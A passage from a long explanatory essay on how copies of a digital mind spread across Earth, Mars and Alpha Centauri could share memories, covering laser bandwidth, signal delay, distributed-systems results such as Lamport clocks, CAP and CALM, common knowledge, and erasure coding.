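*A*ₜ*A*ᵣ/(λ²*d*²),

where *A*ₜ and *A*ᵣ are the areas of the two mirrors and *d* is the distance. Each mirror has an area of 785,000 square metres, and 4.4 light years is 4.16 × 10¹⁶ metres, so the fraction is 3.6 in ten billion. (Square mirrors of the same width would catch 5.8 in ten billion.) A photon of this wavelength carries 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. At one bit per detected photon, 10¹⁵ bits need 0.0002 joules at the receiver and about 560,000 joules at the transmitter, roughly what it takes to boil a litre and a half of water.

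The formula in *Interstellar communication. IV. Benchmarking information carriers* (Hippke, 2017) uses a more conservative constant and gives 1.8 million joules. Either amount is trivial for anyone who can build a kilometre-wide mirror.

The estimate leaves out many difficulties, including aim. After 4.4 light years the beam is about 42,000 km wide, a little over three times Earth's diameter. Earth moves the width of the beam along its orbit in 23 minutes, so the Centauri station would have to aim at where Earth will be 4.4 years later and hold steady to less than a billionth of a radian.

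Starlight is a bigger problem. The brightest star in the Alpha Centauri system would shine about 20 milliwatts onto the receiving mirror. A one-watt laser beside it would deliver less than a billionth of a watt, so before any filtering the star would be tens of millions of times brighter than the signal. A narrow colour filter removes most of the starlight, and a mirror that large could separate the station from the star if its surface were accurate enough. For their much weaker probe, Lubin and colleagues calculate that the receiver would have to dim Proxima by a factor of 810,000 at one micrometre, but by only 1,300 at a shorter, violet wavelength. *Technological Challenges in Low-mass Interstellar Probe Communication* (2020), a follow-up by the same three researchers, also lists noise from other sources, including scattered moonlight, false counts in the detector, and light leaking from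 the laser when it should be off.

Imperfect mirrors, clouds and inefficient lasers and detectors would waste more of the light. If these losses left only one photon in a hundred, the energy needed would rise to about 16 kilowatt-hours, which is still a small amount.

The sum also gives only the energy needed, so the sending time depends on the laser's power. A one-watt laser would take six and a half days to send the state, at 1.8 billion bits per second, about seventy times the rate of the Mars link. Sending it in an hour would take 155 watts and detectors able to register nearly 300 billion photons a second. None of this breaks a law of physics, but nobody has built optics remotely like it.

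### Sending the data as matter

Hippke also considered neutrinos, gravitational waves and other particles, and found nothing better than light for a fast link between two points. The serious alternative is to store the data in an object and send that. Rose and Wright (2004), in *Inscribed matter as an energy-efficient means of communication with an extraterrestrial civilization*, argued that this can take far less energy than radio if the sender isn't in a hurry. A beam spreads out, so the energy needed to send the data rises with the square of the distance. An object arrives whole, and the energy needed to launch it depends on its mass and speed, not on how far it coasts.

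For two large radio dishes 10,000 light years apart, Rose's *Cosmic Communications* estimates that sending matter is better than radio by a factor of 5 × 10¹⁵ if the object needs no shielding, and by 10⁸ once shielding and other overhead are included. Because this overhead is fixed, matter is better at that distance only for messages longer than about 10¹⁴ bits, which would include a 10¹⁵-bit state.

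Sending data on a physical object could take less energy than sending it by laser, even to a star as close as Alpha Centauri and even if the laser uses kilometre-wide mirrors, which are much better than radio dishes. Hippke, Leyland and Learned (2017), in *Interstellar communication. VII. Benchmarking inscribed matter probes*, propose storing data in chains of carbon atoms, at 10²³ bits per gram including packaging. They calculate that such an object, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, would deliver 10¹¹ bits per joule. Sending a 10¹⁵-bit state would take 10,000 joules this way, compared with 560,000 by laser.

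However, a state stored this densely would weigh ten billionths of a gram, and nobody could send such a speck on its own. By the same paper's figures, a graphite shield for the front of a rod two centimetres wide would weigh about nine grams. Even an unshielded one-gram probe would need about 1.8 trillion joules to reach a fifth of the speed of light, and the kilometre-wide laser link could send three million states with that energy. The probe would save energy only if it carried more than three million states. With the carbon chains it could carry about thirty times that many, but with DNA, at 5 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, it would carry fewer.

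In the magazine Astronomy, the physicist Paul Horowitz doubted that anyone could launch an unguided pellet and have it reach its target. The astronomer Woodruff Sullivan questioned whether energy per bit is the right thing to minimise. For copies trying to stay alike it often won't be, since the probe would take 22 years to reach Alpha Centauri and its data would be about 18 years older on arrival than data sent by laser. Matter suits large amounts of data that will still be useful decades later, such as the saved state from which a new copy starts. Lasers could then carry the updates.

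Within the solar system, shipping data can be faster than transmitting it. A 10¹⁵-bit state is 125 terabytes, which would fit on about 250 memory cards of the kind Hippke and colleagues describe. A spacecraft could carry them to Mars in about seven months, less than half the 463 days the Mars link would need.

### Is bandwidth a lasting limit?

Sandberg quotes the network engineer David Clark as saying that "Bandwidth problems can be cured with money", whereas the speed of light is fixed. Money can buy more bandwidth in several ways. A transmitter with twice the power sends twice as many photons, doubling the width of both mirrors lets the receiver catch sixteen times as many, and operators can run several beams side by side. Sandberg finds that a single channel would meet a new source of noise at around 5 × 10²⁰ bits per second, when gamma rays start to turn into pairs of particles, but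 existing links are far slower.

For keeping a few human-speed minds approximately in sync, then, bandwidth is an engineering problem, and engineers have more or less solved it between Earth and Mars. Even at Alpha Centauri, a laser link with very large optics could deliver knowledge far faster than a human-like mind could absorb it. Exact synchronisation is harder because the progress that improves the links may also produce larger, faster minds with more to send. The energy needed to send each extra bit rises with the square of the distance. Copies that let their states grow as fast as their technology allows could therefore run short of bandwidth however advanced that technology becomes.

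## What does delay rule out, however good the link?

Even with unlimited bandwidth, latency would keep the Earth copies behind the Mars copy. If a signal takes *T* seconds to arrive and the Mars copy produces *r* bits of new information per second after compression, the Earth copies are always missing the latest *rT* bits. Better predictions of what the Mars copy is doing would lower *r*, but nobody on Earth can guess that Wim is about to say he is ill.

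The table uses the rate of ten bits per second that Zheng and Meister found for human tasks, and assumes that the minds never sleep.

| Where the sender runs | One-way delay | News missing at human speed | The delay as a mind 1,000 times faster would experience it | News missing at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 13 bits | 22 minutes | 13,000 bits |
| Mars | 12 minutes | 7,200 bits | 8.3 days | 7.2 million bits |
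| Near Alpha Centauri | 4.4 years | 1.4 billion bits | 4,400 years | 1.4 trillion bits |

If the copies run at human speed, the information that a copy on Mars has not yet received from Earth amounts to about 1,400 words of English, which is a problem only if some of it is urgent. For a copy at Alpha Centauri, the missing information is as large as Landauer's estimate of everything a person remembers from a lifetime.

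For exact synchronisation, the gap is far larger. If a day's changes to the synapses take up 200 gigabytes, as in the earlier illustration, twelve minutes' changes take up about 1.7 gigabytes. Over 4.4 years the product *rT* would be about 320 terabytes, which is more than the whole state because *rT* counts a synapse again each time it changes. An Earth copy could match the Mars copy exactly if the Mars copy stopped thinking until its update had arrived and the Earth copy had loaded it, but they would differ as soon as both resumed having their own experiences.

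Quantum entanglement can't carry a message, so it can't get around the speed of light, though some readers of the online essay *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* hoped it would. Another reader, Howard Landman, explained that whatever one person does to their half of an entangled pair, the person with the other half sees the same statistics. Sandberg considers wormholes, which would remove the delay if anyone could build them, but they need negative energy and physics may forbid them.

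### How far can one mind stretch?

Copies that want to stay in step can slow down, so that less happens while a signal is on its way. Sandberg measures how much delay matters with the ratio

*S* = length / (signal speed × cycle time),

where the cycle time is how long one basic step of processing takes. If *S* is well below 1, news from the far end arrives before the next step. If it is large, every part of the system takes many steps using old information. For the human brain, Sandberg uses a length of 0.1 metres, signals that travel at 100 metres per second, and a cycle of a thousandth of a second, which gives *S* = 1. Writing in 1999, he put a microprocessor at between 0.001 and 0.01 and the Internet at about 3.

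A human mind acts as a whole over a few tenths of a second. Sandberg concludes that a human-like digital mind running at normal speed could span at most about 30,000 km, which light covers in a tenth of a second, before delays forced it to slow down. Such a mind could spread over the whole Earth but couldn't reach the Moon, which is thirteen times too far away. By the same standard, a mind that included both Earth and Mars, twelve light-minutes apart, would have to run 7,200 times slower than a human. A mind that stretched from Earth to Alpha Centauri would do a little over two seconds of human thinking per century.

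Sandberg's later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* works out the size limit for a spherical computer of radius *R*. A signal takes 2*R*/*c* seconds to cross it, where *c* is the speed of light. If signals have to cross within one cycle of *t* seconds, *R* must be less than *tc*/2, or *tc*/4 if a reply has to come back within the cycle too. With a cycle of a billionth of a second, *R* can be no more than 15 centimetres. A sphere with a radius of 6,000 km, slightly smaller than Earth, could run at 25 cycles per second. That isn't hopelessly slow, since neurons fire at most about 100 times per second.

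Sandberg thinks a mind above this size could stay unified as a slow whole made of fast parts. He points out that the brain already works this way. Fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower systems made up of many of them step in when needed. The conscious mind regards itself as the source of actions that began several hundred milliseconds before it became aware of them, and it feels unified despite the delays. Sandberg conjectures that more levels would allow much larger minds. His later post extends the idea to civilisations. The universe might seem to move at a convenient speed to a civilisation even if it seems frozen to the individual members.

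Keith Henson, the engineer who wrote *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, is more doubtful. He expects uploaded people to compete to think faster, perhaps reaching a million times human speed. At that speed, a reply from a spacecraft ten light years away would seem to take 20 million years. Henson mistakenly says that a reply from the far side of Earth's orbit would seem to take 2,169 years. Light makes the round trip in 33 minutes, which would seem like about 63 years. His estimate for conversation is more accurate. People who wanted answers within two subjective seconds would have to live within 300 metres of each other. Henson imagines up to 28 million of them on a sphere of that width, deep in the ocean for cooling.

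One of his readers replied that a fast mind could work on a thousand other projects while it waited. That would relieve the boredom, but it wouldn't shorten the delay.

Henson assumes that people will want to be both fast and in conversation, whereas Sandberg's hierarchy gives up conversation between distant parts and a lot of control. The slow whole could decide what sort of promises its parts should make, but it couldn't advise the Mars copy while Wim was waiting for an answer. The brain is weak evidence that such a mind would stay unified across very large distances, because the brain's *S* is about 1, whereas *S* is over a billion for human-speed copies on Earth and at Alpha Centauri with a cycle of a tenth of a second.

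### Putting events in order

Computer scientists have studied similar problems since the 1970s, because large organisations keep the same records on several machines. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, calls a system distributed if messages take a significant time compared with the time between events in one of its parts. This definition includes a single computer if its parts are fast enough. Lamport later said the paper grew out of a note by Paul Johnson and Bob Thomas about maintaining duplicate databases.

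Suppose the Mars copy and one Earth copy share a bank account containing $100, and each keeps its own record of the balance. The Mars copy spends $80 on treatment for Wim. Four minutes later, the Earth copy spends $70 on computer time. Each sees $100 in its record and thinks it can afford the purchase, but together they overdraw the account by $50.

Lamport defines "happened before" without using a clock. One event happened before another if the same process did both in that order, if the first was sending a message and the second was receiving it, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. Lamport calls two events *concurrent* when no chain connects them in either direction. The two purchases are concurrent because neither could have influenced the other, even though an astronomer would put them four minutes apart. As Lamport notes, this resembles special relativity,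 in which observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two such events came first.

The copies can still agree on an order. Each keeps a counter, raises it at every event, and attaches its value to every message. If a message arrives with a value at or above the receiver's counter, the receiver raises its counter past that value. Effects then always have higher numbers than their causes, and a fixed ranking of the copies settles ties. If the Mars copy's purchase is numbered 6 and the Earth copy's is numbered 4, every copy will list the Earth purchase first, although it happened later by the clock. The Earth copy gets its computer time, and the bank refuses the $80.

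But neither copy can tell immediately whether its purchase will stand. In Lamport's scheme, a copy can carry out a command only after it has learned of every command with an equal or lower number that the other copies have issued. The Mars copy would have to wait at least twelve minutes. If the Centauri copy shared the account too, every copy would have to wait at least 4.4 years. If any copy stopped communicating, none of them could spend.

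### One balance, always up to date

The copies could avoid the wait by spending first and settling the order later, but then they might overdraw the account. In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed that a sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch later proved a version of his claim, now known as the *CAP theorem*, for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Their paper *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* defines a service as consistent if it gives the same answers as one central server handling every request in turn. A service is available if every request eventually gets an answer. A partition splits the network into groups that can't communicate. If that can happen, no service that lets people read and change shared data can guarantee both consistency and availability.

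To prove this, suppose the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and cuts the link, and someone asks the Earth copy for the balance. The Mars copy may have spent $80 of the $100 since the link went down, or nothing. Everything the Earth copy can observe is the same in both cases, so it must respond the same way in both, however intelligent it is. If it answers "$100" or "$20", it will be wrong in one of the cases. If it waits for the link to come back, it gives no answer until then.

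According to *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015), this trade-off was already known in the 1970s, before Brewer described it. Gilbert and Lynch add that, in practice, a message delayed long enough is equivalent to a lost one. An Earth copy that needs an answer today is therefore in effect always cut off from the Centauri copy, even when the link works perfectly.

A similar trade-off remains whenever the link works. Hagit Attiya and Jennifer Welch studied it for shared computer memory in the 1990s. Suppose the Mars copy takes *w* seconds to complete a purchase, and the Earth copy then immediately checks the balance, which takes *u* seconds. If *w* + *u* is less than *T*, the Earth copy gets its answer before any sign of the purchase can reach it, so it sees the old balance. To guarantee the right answer, the copies must slow down purchases, balance checks, or both.

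Spending takes even longer if each copy must be free to spend the whole balance. Suppose a purchase takes the Earth copy *e* seconds and the Mars copy *m* seconds, including any time spent waiting for news. If *e* + *m* is less than the round-trip signal time, 2*T*, the copies can start purchases at times that let both finish before either hears about the other's. Together they can then overdraw the account. To rule that out, *e* + *m* must be at least 2*T*, which is 24 minutes for Mars and 8.8 years for Alpha Centauri.

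The copies can choose how to share the wait. They could each wait for *T*, using synchronised clocks. Or the Earth copy could hold the account and spend instantly, while the Mars copy asks permission and waits the full 24 minutes. Database engineers call the two trade-offs PACELC: if there is a partition, choose availability or consistency; else, choose latency or consistency.

They could also change the task. If they divide the money in advance, each can spend its own $50 without asking, but then the Mars copy could not buy the $80 treatment on its own. Gilbert and Lynch describe systems whose designers make different choices for different parts of the work. The copies might likewise make small purchases at once and wait for approval of large ones.

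Alternatively, the copies could accept mistakes and correct them afterwards, as online shops do. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) gives the example of a shop that sells an item without checking every warehouse, finds that it has run out, and sends the customer an apology and a coupon. This works for most goods, but less well if the Mars copy has already spent the money on an operation, which can't be undone.

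### What the copies can combine without waiting

Coordination slows computer systems down even when all the machines are in one building. Hellerstein and Alvaro cite work in which some of the best systems for storing and looking up data spent 90% of their time waiting for coordination, and a system that did without it ran over a hundred times faster. They ask which tasks need coordination at all, and illustrate the answer with two routine jobs in large computer systems.

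One job is to find deadlocks, in which several programs each wait for another in a loop. The machines share records of which program is waiting for which. Once any machine has records of a complete loop, it can report a deadlock, because further records from the others can't remove the loop. The other job is garbage collection, which frees memory that no program can reach any more. A machine can't safely delete an item until every machine has reported that it has no path to it, because any machine that hasn't reported might still have one.

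Finding deadlocks is a *monotonic* task, meaning that new information can add conclusions but never force anyone to withdraw one. In symbols, a program *P* is monotonic if, whenever the information *S* is part of the information *T*, *P*(*S*) is part of *P*(*T*). According to the *CALM theorem* (for "consistency as logical monotonicity"), a program can give consistent results on many machines without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Consistency here means only that the result doesn't depend on the order in which messages arrive. The machines' information can still be out of date, so the *rT* gap remains.

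Hellerstein conjectured this in 2010, and Tom Ameloot and colleagues later proved it for a formal model of databases. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) gives a more general proof of both directions. *Complete CALM* (2026) describes the guarantee as meaning that the machines could always reach some common state without contradicting what they have already reported, though not that they will reach it.

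A corollary of the theorem is that monotonic tasks are exactly those that a machine can do without knowing which other machines are in the network. The Centauri copy can't know how many copies exist on Earth today, but it can still do these tasks.

Engineers have built this idea into *conflict-free replicated data types*, or CRDTs. A CRDT's contents can only move forward in some agreed sense, and any two versions merge into a single version that includes everything from both. The simplest CRDT is a set that machines can add items to but never remove items from. Two versions merge by pooling their items, and the order makes no difference. To delete an item, a machine adds a marker called a *tombstone*, and the other machines then ignore the item. Recovering the storage space is harder because all the machines have to agree that the item can be erased. With a copy at Alpha Centauri, reaching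 agreement would take years, though it could happen in the background.

Spending can also be recorded in a CRDT. The Mars and Earth copies each keep a running total of their own spending, which can only rise. When they exchange records, they keep the higher total for each copy. Both end up with $80 for Mars and $70 for Earth, and calculate a balance of minus $50. They agree on the balance, but the account is overdrawn. Later news can't disprove "we have spent at least $80", but it can disprove "there is enough left for this purchase".

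Much of what a mind contains includes something that only accumulates and something that later news can overturn.

| Content | What the copies can combine without waiting | What they must wait to be sure of |
|---|---|---|
| Facts witnessed | That Wim said, on a certain date, that he was ill | That nobody else knows |
| Changed opinions | What each copy thought, when and why | Which opinion all the copies hold now |
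| Promises | A list of the promises each copy has made | That no other copy has made a conflicting one |
| Decisions to spend | A record of purchases, including those from each copy's own budget | That a purchase from shared money won't overdraw the account |

Facts are the easiest to keep in sync if the copies store them with their dates. "Wim is ill" may stop being true, but it will always be true that he said so on a particular evening.

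Opinions are harder because a mind normally replaces an old opinion with a new one, and replacement is not monotonic. Suppose the Mars copy has come to trust Wim's supervisor, while the Earth copy has come to distrust her. They could agree by adopting the opinion with the higher event number, but if the two changes of mind were concurrent, the choice would be close to arbitrary. A better rule would keep both opinions and the reasons for them, and let each copy reconsider with all the evidence, though they might still reach different conclusions.

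Suppose that on the evening the Mars copy promised Wim to keep his secret, the Earth copy promised the mission's doctor to report any illness it heard about. Each promise was reasonable when made, and no link could have warned either copy in time. To be certain of avoiding a conflict, the Mars copy would have had to ask Wim to wait 24 minutes while it checked with Earth, or 8.8 years to check with the Centauri copy as well. A more practical solution is for the copies to agree in advance on what each may make promises about.

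Some tasks that seem to need coordination can be redesigned to avoid it. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe online shopping carts in which customers add and remove items freely, but an order that arrives before some of these changes will miss them. To prevent this, the order can include a list of the changes it depends on, and each server holds the order until it has processed them all. Copies of a mind could attach to a decision a list of the memories it relies on, and the receiver could wait for those memories before acting on it.

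### Knowing that the others know

Even when the copies have the same information, they may not know that they do. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define a fact as *common knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They show that a group needs common knowledge to act at exactly the same moment if no member will act without being sure that the others will too.

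Their main example is an old puzzle about two generals camped on opposite hills. If they attack together, they will win, but if only one attacks, he will lose. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. But A doesn't know that it arrived, so General B sends back a confirmation. Then B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm that, and so on.

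No number of confirmations is enough. Suppose some plan worked, and take the smallest number of delivered messages it would need. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it got through. Since the plan guarantees that both generals attack if either does, the other must attack even if that message never arrives. The last message was therefore unnecessary, so the number wasn't the smallest after all. With no messages, B doesn't know about the attack, so no plan works. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that if messages may fail to arrive, they can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without them. They can't even guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will.

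Even when every message arrives, a small uncertainty in the delay can keep the copies from reaching common knowledge. Suppose messages from Mars take either exactly twelve minutes or a millisecond longer, and the copies' clocks aren't synchronised. After twelve minutes and one millisecond, the Mars copy can be sure that the Earth copy has its message. But the Earth copy doesn't know exactly when the message left, so it must wait a millisecond after receiving it to be sure that the Mars copy knows this. Each further level of "Mars knows that Earth knows" takes another millisecond. The copies can reach a thousand levels in about a second, but common knowledge needs infinitely many, so they never reach it.

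Uncertainty about the delay, not the delay itself, prevents common knowledge here. If the message always took exactly twelve minutes, and this were already common knowledge, its contents would become common knowledge the moment it arrived. A perfect shared clock would also work if the message stated when it was sent and the copies knew the longest it could take. But Halpern and Moses argue that all real systems have some uncertainty about timing. By this standard, people in the same room can't gain common knowledge either, because they never take in a remark at exactly the same instant.

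People make plans all the time, so they evidently manage with something weaker than common knowledge. Halpern and Moses define several weaker forms. In one, everyone learns the fact within a short interval and knows that everyone else does too. In another, the agreement refers to a time on each member's own clock. Members can also safely act as if they had true common knowledge, as long as nothing they observe will ever contradict it. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023), from a later literature in economics, offers another definition of common knowledge for changing situations in which the traditional kind doesn't arise.

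If messages sometimes get lost, the copies can settle for a high probability of delivery. Suppose each message has an independent one-in-ten chance of being lost. If the Mars copy sends the same message ten times, the chance that none arrives is one in ten billion.

The copies could agree to change the rules for their bank account at noon on a certain date. A day's notice would be plenty if the change involved only Earth and Mars. If their clocks agreed to within a second, all the copies that had received the message would switch within a second of one another. To include the Centauri copy, they would have to send the message more than 4.4 years ahead, or nearly nine years if they wanted a confirmation before the date arrived.

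## Would it be worth keeping unused memory the same everywhere?

Memories formed before the copying stay the same in every copy without any messages, as long as nothing alters them. Keeping the copies in sync takes work because they form new memories, reorganise old ones as they learn, and lose some as their storage decays.

Recalling a memory can also change it, at least in people. Neuroscientists call this *reconsolidation*. *On the destabilization of maladaptive memory* (Radiske, Cahill and colleagues, 2024) explains that recalling a long-established memory can make it unstable, and the brain must then make new proteins to stabilise it again. The memory may incorporate new information in the process. *Controlling unwanted memories*, a review, describes an experiment by Hupbach and colleagues in which people learned a set of 20 objects and, two days later, a second set. Those who were reminded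 of the first set before learning the second later included objects from the second set when recalling the first. Another team found a similar effect in people's memories of a museum visit.

The evidence on fear is more mixed. One team reported that training people out of a learned fear had a more lasting effect if they were reminded of the fear ten minutes beforehand. According to *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, only a minority of later studies replicated this. *The standard reconsolidation protocol for auditory fear-conditioning does not account for fear* reports a flaw in a common test based on fear of a sound, but says much of the other evidence for reconsolidation is unaffected.

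If a digital mind's memory worked like this, the shared memories that its copies recalled most often would drift apart fastest, and unused memories would stay more alike. But if an emulated brain stores its memories in overlapping sets of connections, learning something new could still alter an old memory that the copy hadn't recalled.

Even a memory whose bits never change can become unreadable if the mind around it changes. In *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards*, a blog essay labelled speculative, Beren (2026) compares this to old websites that modern browsers can't display. Beren's remedy is for the mind to convert its old memories from time to time into a form it can still use, much as a computer's working memory (DRAM) has to keep renewing the electric charges that hold its bits before they leak away. Copies that did this separately would probably end up with different bits,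 even if the memories meant the same to all of them. They could instead leave the mind's saved state from the day of copying untouched, and run it whenever they needed a mind that could still read the old memories.

### Send, fetch or do without

On the evening of the promise, the Mars copy heard a noisy pump in the next room. Suppose the pump fails a week later, and the noise turns out to have been the first sign of the fault. The memory could now help any copy with the same model of pump. The Mars copy can send the memory to the others in advance, they can fetch it if they need it, or they can do without it.

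A simple rule is to send a memory in advance if

*pL* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the receiver will need it, *L* is what the receiver would lose by waiting for it, and *c* is the cost of sending and storing it. A receiver that can't wait can always do without, so *L* is never more than the memory is worth. This is ordinary expected-cost reasoning, not a result from research on digital minds, and the prices in the following example are guesses. Suppose that sending and storing a recording of the noise costs one cent, that each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of needing it, that a copy's time is worth $100 an hour, and that replacing a wrecked pump costs $10,000.

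| | Moon | Near Alpha Centauri |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a reply | 2.6 seconds | 8.8 years |
| Loss from waiting | 7 cents of the copy's time | $10,000, because the pump breaks first |
| Chance of need × loss | 0.007 cents | $10 |
| Better choice | Fetch if needed | Send in advance |
| Chance of need above which sending pays | 14% | One in a million |

The answer for the Moon changes if the minds are faster. A copy running at a thousand times human speed would experience the 2.6-second wait as 43 minutes. If an hour of its thinking is still worth $100, it loses $72 by waiting, so sending the memory in advance becomes worthwhile.

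Lacking a memory costs less if the copy can work out the answer for itself. Beren thinks this will be common at the edge of a civilisation that spreads through space, because a distant probe can't wait for an answer from home, even if it only rediscovers what people there already know. But even if the Centauri copy could diagnose the pump in time with 20 hours of work, the expected cost of lacking the memory would still be $2, which is 200 times the cost of sending it.

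Some memories also can't be recovered by any amount of work. In a later essay, Beren (2026) contrasts the theory of relativity, which somebody else would have found within a decade or two without Einstein, with a Dolly Parton song, which nobody else would have written. Beren is discussing what makes something individual, but the contrast applies to memory too. The Centauri copy could rediscover how pumps fail, but it could never work out what Wim said about his uncle. So if two memories are equally likely to be useful and equally valuable, the copies should prioritize the one that the receiver could not reconstruct.

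### What to take to another star

A copy that leaves for Alpha Centauri should take nearly all of its state. With the kilometre-wide mirrors described earlier, leaving out half would save only enough energy to boil about three-quarters of a litre of water, and if the copy later needed anything from the missing half, it would have to wait 8.8 years to get it.

Choosing what to leave out would also be hard. Schwitzgebel and Herrmann (2016) imagine a group mind with 200 humanoid bodies on a planet, linked to a central processor on a starship in orbit. A body that walks into a field of flowers might want to download botanical information, the history of the place, methods for detecting landmines, or the language of the people whose border it has just crossed. It can wait to see what it meets and then ask the ship, which is only a fraction of a second away, whereas a copy bound for another star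 has to guess years ahead what it will need.

Later updates are worth less the further they travel. If some news loses half its usefulness every two years, only 22% is left when it reaches the Centauri copy, whereas news that takes twenty years to lose half its usefulness still has 86%. If the Centauri copy asks for information instead, the answer arrives 8.8 years later and is already 4.4 years old, the same age as news in a regular stream of updates. So the Earth copies should send durable knowledge without waiting to be asked. Questions from Centauri would still be useful for things that nobody on Earth would have thought to send.

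### The case for sharing everything

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) suggests that copies of a digital mind could synchronise their databases periodically, so that each knows what all the others have recently learned. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of that chapter, claims only that sharing memories would be possible "at least for some forms of AI". Sharing would be much easier for a mind that kept its memories as separate records than for an emulation.

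Copies that shared everything would be interchangeable. If the Mars copy broke down, another could take over its work without asking who Wim was. No single accident would destroy anything they had all received, and nobody would have to decide what was worth sending. If Landauer's estimate is right, the Mars link could send a day's lasting memories in five thousandths of a second, so sorting them would take longer than sending them. That isn't true of a day's changes to the synapses, which would take up most of the link's time.

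A copy could store the others' memories unread, like books in a library, rather than absorb them as fast as they arrived. Schwitzgebel and Herrmann doubt there is a sharp line between such a library and a memory. They imagine a robot that reads a book, then keeps a digital version on a shelf, then in a pocket, then in a USB port, and finally inside its body. There is no obvious point at which the book becomes something the robot remembers.

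But a memory can come to mind without anyone looking for it, unlike a book in a library. The recording of the pump is useful only if a copy that hears a similar noise thinks to look for it. The archive would therefore need to search itself constantly for anything that resembled what the copy was seeing and hearing. Schwitzgebel and Herrmann describe something close to this, in which a body that glimpses a possible predator automatically calls up information about predators.

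### The case for knowing who knows what

If *N* copies each store what all *N* have learned, total storage grows with *N*². A thousand copies that had each lived one lifetime would store a million lifetimes of memories. Schwitzgebel and Herrmann think it would be more efficient to keep rarely needed information on the ship than to store it 200 times. In their design, each body permanently keeps basic skills such as walking, and downloads others, such as piloting or butterfly catching, when it needs them.

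Specialisation is another reason for copies to differ. In Robin Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist responds to a proposal by Carl Shulman for keeping emulations loyal to a group. Each emulation would work for a short time, after which its operators would delete it and start a fresh copy from the same saved state. Hanson objects that this could greatly reduce innovation. When copies adapt to different tasks, there may be no easy way to combine everything they have learned into one mind, and the mind that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. (The two also disagree about whether shared values are worth their cost, which is a separate question.)

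Hanson's point is stronger for skills than for stored facts. Knowing about a pump doesn't make anyone a worse surgeon. It gives the surgeon slightly more to search through, but as Beren notes, with a very good index the work of searching should grow only with the logarithm of the amount stored. If each step of a search rules out half of what remains, doubling the archive adds one step.

Privacy is a more serious problem, since Wim's secret could leak from any place that stores it. The Mars copy could encrypt the memory before sending it, so that the other copies could store it without being able to read it. But then someone must keep the key safe, and if only the Mars copy has it, losing that copy would also mean losing the memory.

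People in groups often manage without all remembering the same things. In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term *transactive memory* for when members of a group remember different things and keep track of who knows what. One partner in a couple may remember birthdays and the other when the car needs servicing. In an experiment Wegner and two colleagues published in 1991, dating couples remembered more between them than pairs of strangers did. But when the experimenters told each person which topics to remember, the couples did worse than the strangers, apparently because the instructions clashed with the division they already had. *Transactive Memory Reconstructed*, a philosophical paper, argues that people who reconstruct a shared experience together can sometimes form a single system that remembers it.

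For copies of a mind, the equivalent would be a directory of which copy holds which memories. An entry such as "the Mars copy knows what a failing pump sounds like" is far shorter than the recording, so every copy could have the complete directory even if none had all the memories. Entries would need careful wording, because "Wim's illness: ask the Mars copy" reveals that Wim is ill. The directory would work well between the Earth and the Moon, but for a copy at Alpha Centauri, most of the memories listed would arrive too late to be useful.

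### Protecting a memory without copying it everywhere

*Erasure coding* can protect a memory from loss as reliably as full copies while using less storage. It divides a record into pieces and calculates some extra pieces from them, so the owners can rebuild the record even if several pieces are missing.

Suppose a record consists of two numbers, 4 and 7. Two sites on Earth store one number each. The Moon stores their sum, 11, and Mars stores the first number plus twice the second, 18. If both sites on Earth burn down, the copies can subtract 11 from 18 to get 7, then subtract 7 from 11 to get 4. Any two of the four sites are enough to recover the record. Each site stores half a record's worth of data, so together they use the space of two full records. (The 11 and 18 are larger than the original numbers, but practical codes use arithmetic that keeps every piece the same size.) Storing full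 copies instead would take the space of three records to survive the loss of any two sites.

Suppose each site independently has a 1% chance of losing its data in a given year. If two sites hold full copies, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000. The four half-sized pieces take the same total storage, but the owners lose the record only if at least three sites fail, and the chance of that is about one in 250,000. However, no site can read the record alone, so a copy has to wait for at least one piece from elsewhere. Erasure coding therefore suits memories that nobody expects to need quickly.

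The pieces can also decay. Sandberg points out in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* that heat, quantum tunnelling and cosmic rays start to cause errors once components are small enough. The errors would occur in different places in different copies, so even untouched memories would slowly diverge. A piece with undetected damage is worse than a missing one, because the rebuilt record will be wrong. To catch damage, each site can store a short hash of its piece and regularly check the piece against it. If the check fails, the site discards the piece and recalculates it from two others.

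Checking more often makes the sites much less likely to lose the record. If each piece has a 1% chance of decaying each year and nobody checks for ten years, the chance of losing the record is about one in 300. If the sites check every year and repair any decayed pieces, the chance over the same ten years falls to about one in 25,000.

If the Centauri copy had to ask Earth for a replacement piece, it would wait 8.8 years while its other pieces kept decaying. That is too slow for routine repairs, so it would do better to spread spare pieces around its own station and rely on Earth only after a disaster.

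### Would a very large mind hold the same contents throughout?

Writers who discuss very large minds have mostly asked how fast they could think and whether their parts would want the same things. Their remarks on memory contents suggest that the parts would differ. Hanson observes that parts of large systems often adapt to local conditions. He also expects patches of uniformity, because it would be efficient to train one emulation intensively for a range of tasks and then copy it for every job in that range. All the accountants might remember the same training but have little in common with the engineers.

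Beren imagines something more like a computer program with a library of functions. A small mind inside a larger one would mainly decide which skills and memories to load and when to use them, and would store few of its own. Sandberg's physics partly fits this. Processors produce a lot of heat and work best when they are small and close together, so he expects a planet-sized computer would either use low-heat computing or consist mostly of passive storage. If it were mostly storage, small clusters of processors would be spread through a very large archive, and each could fetch what it needed.

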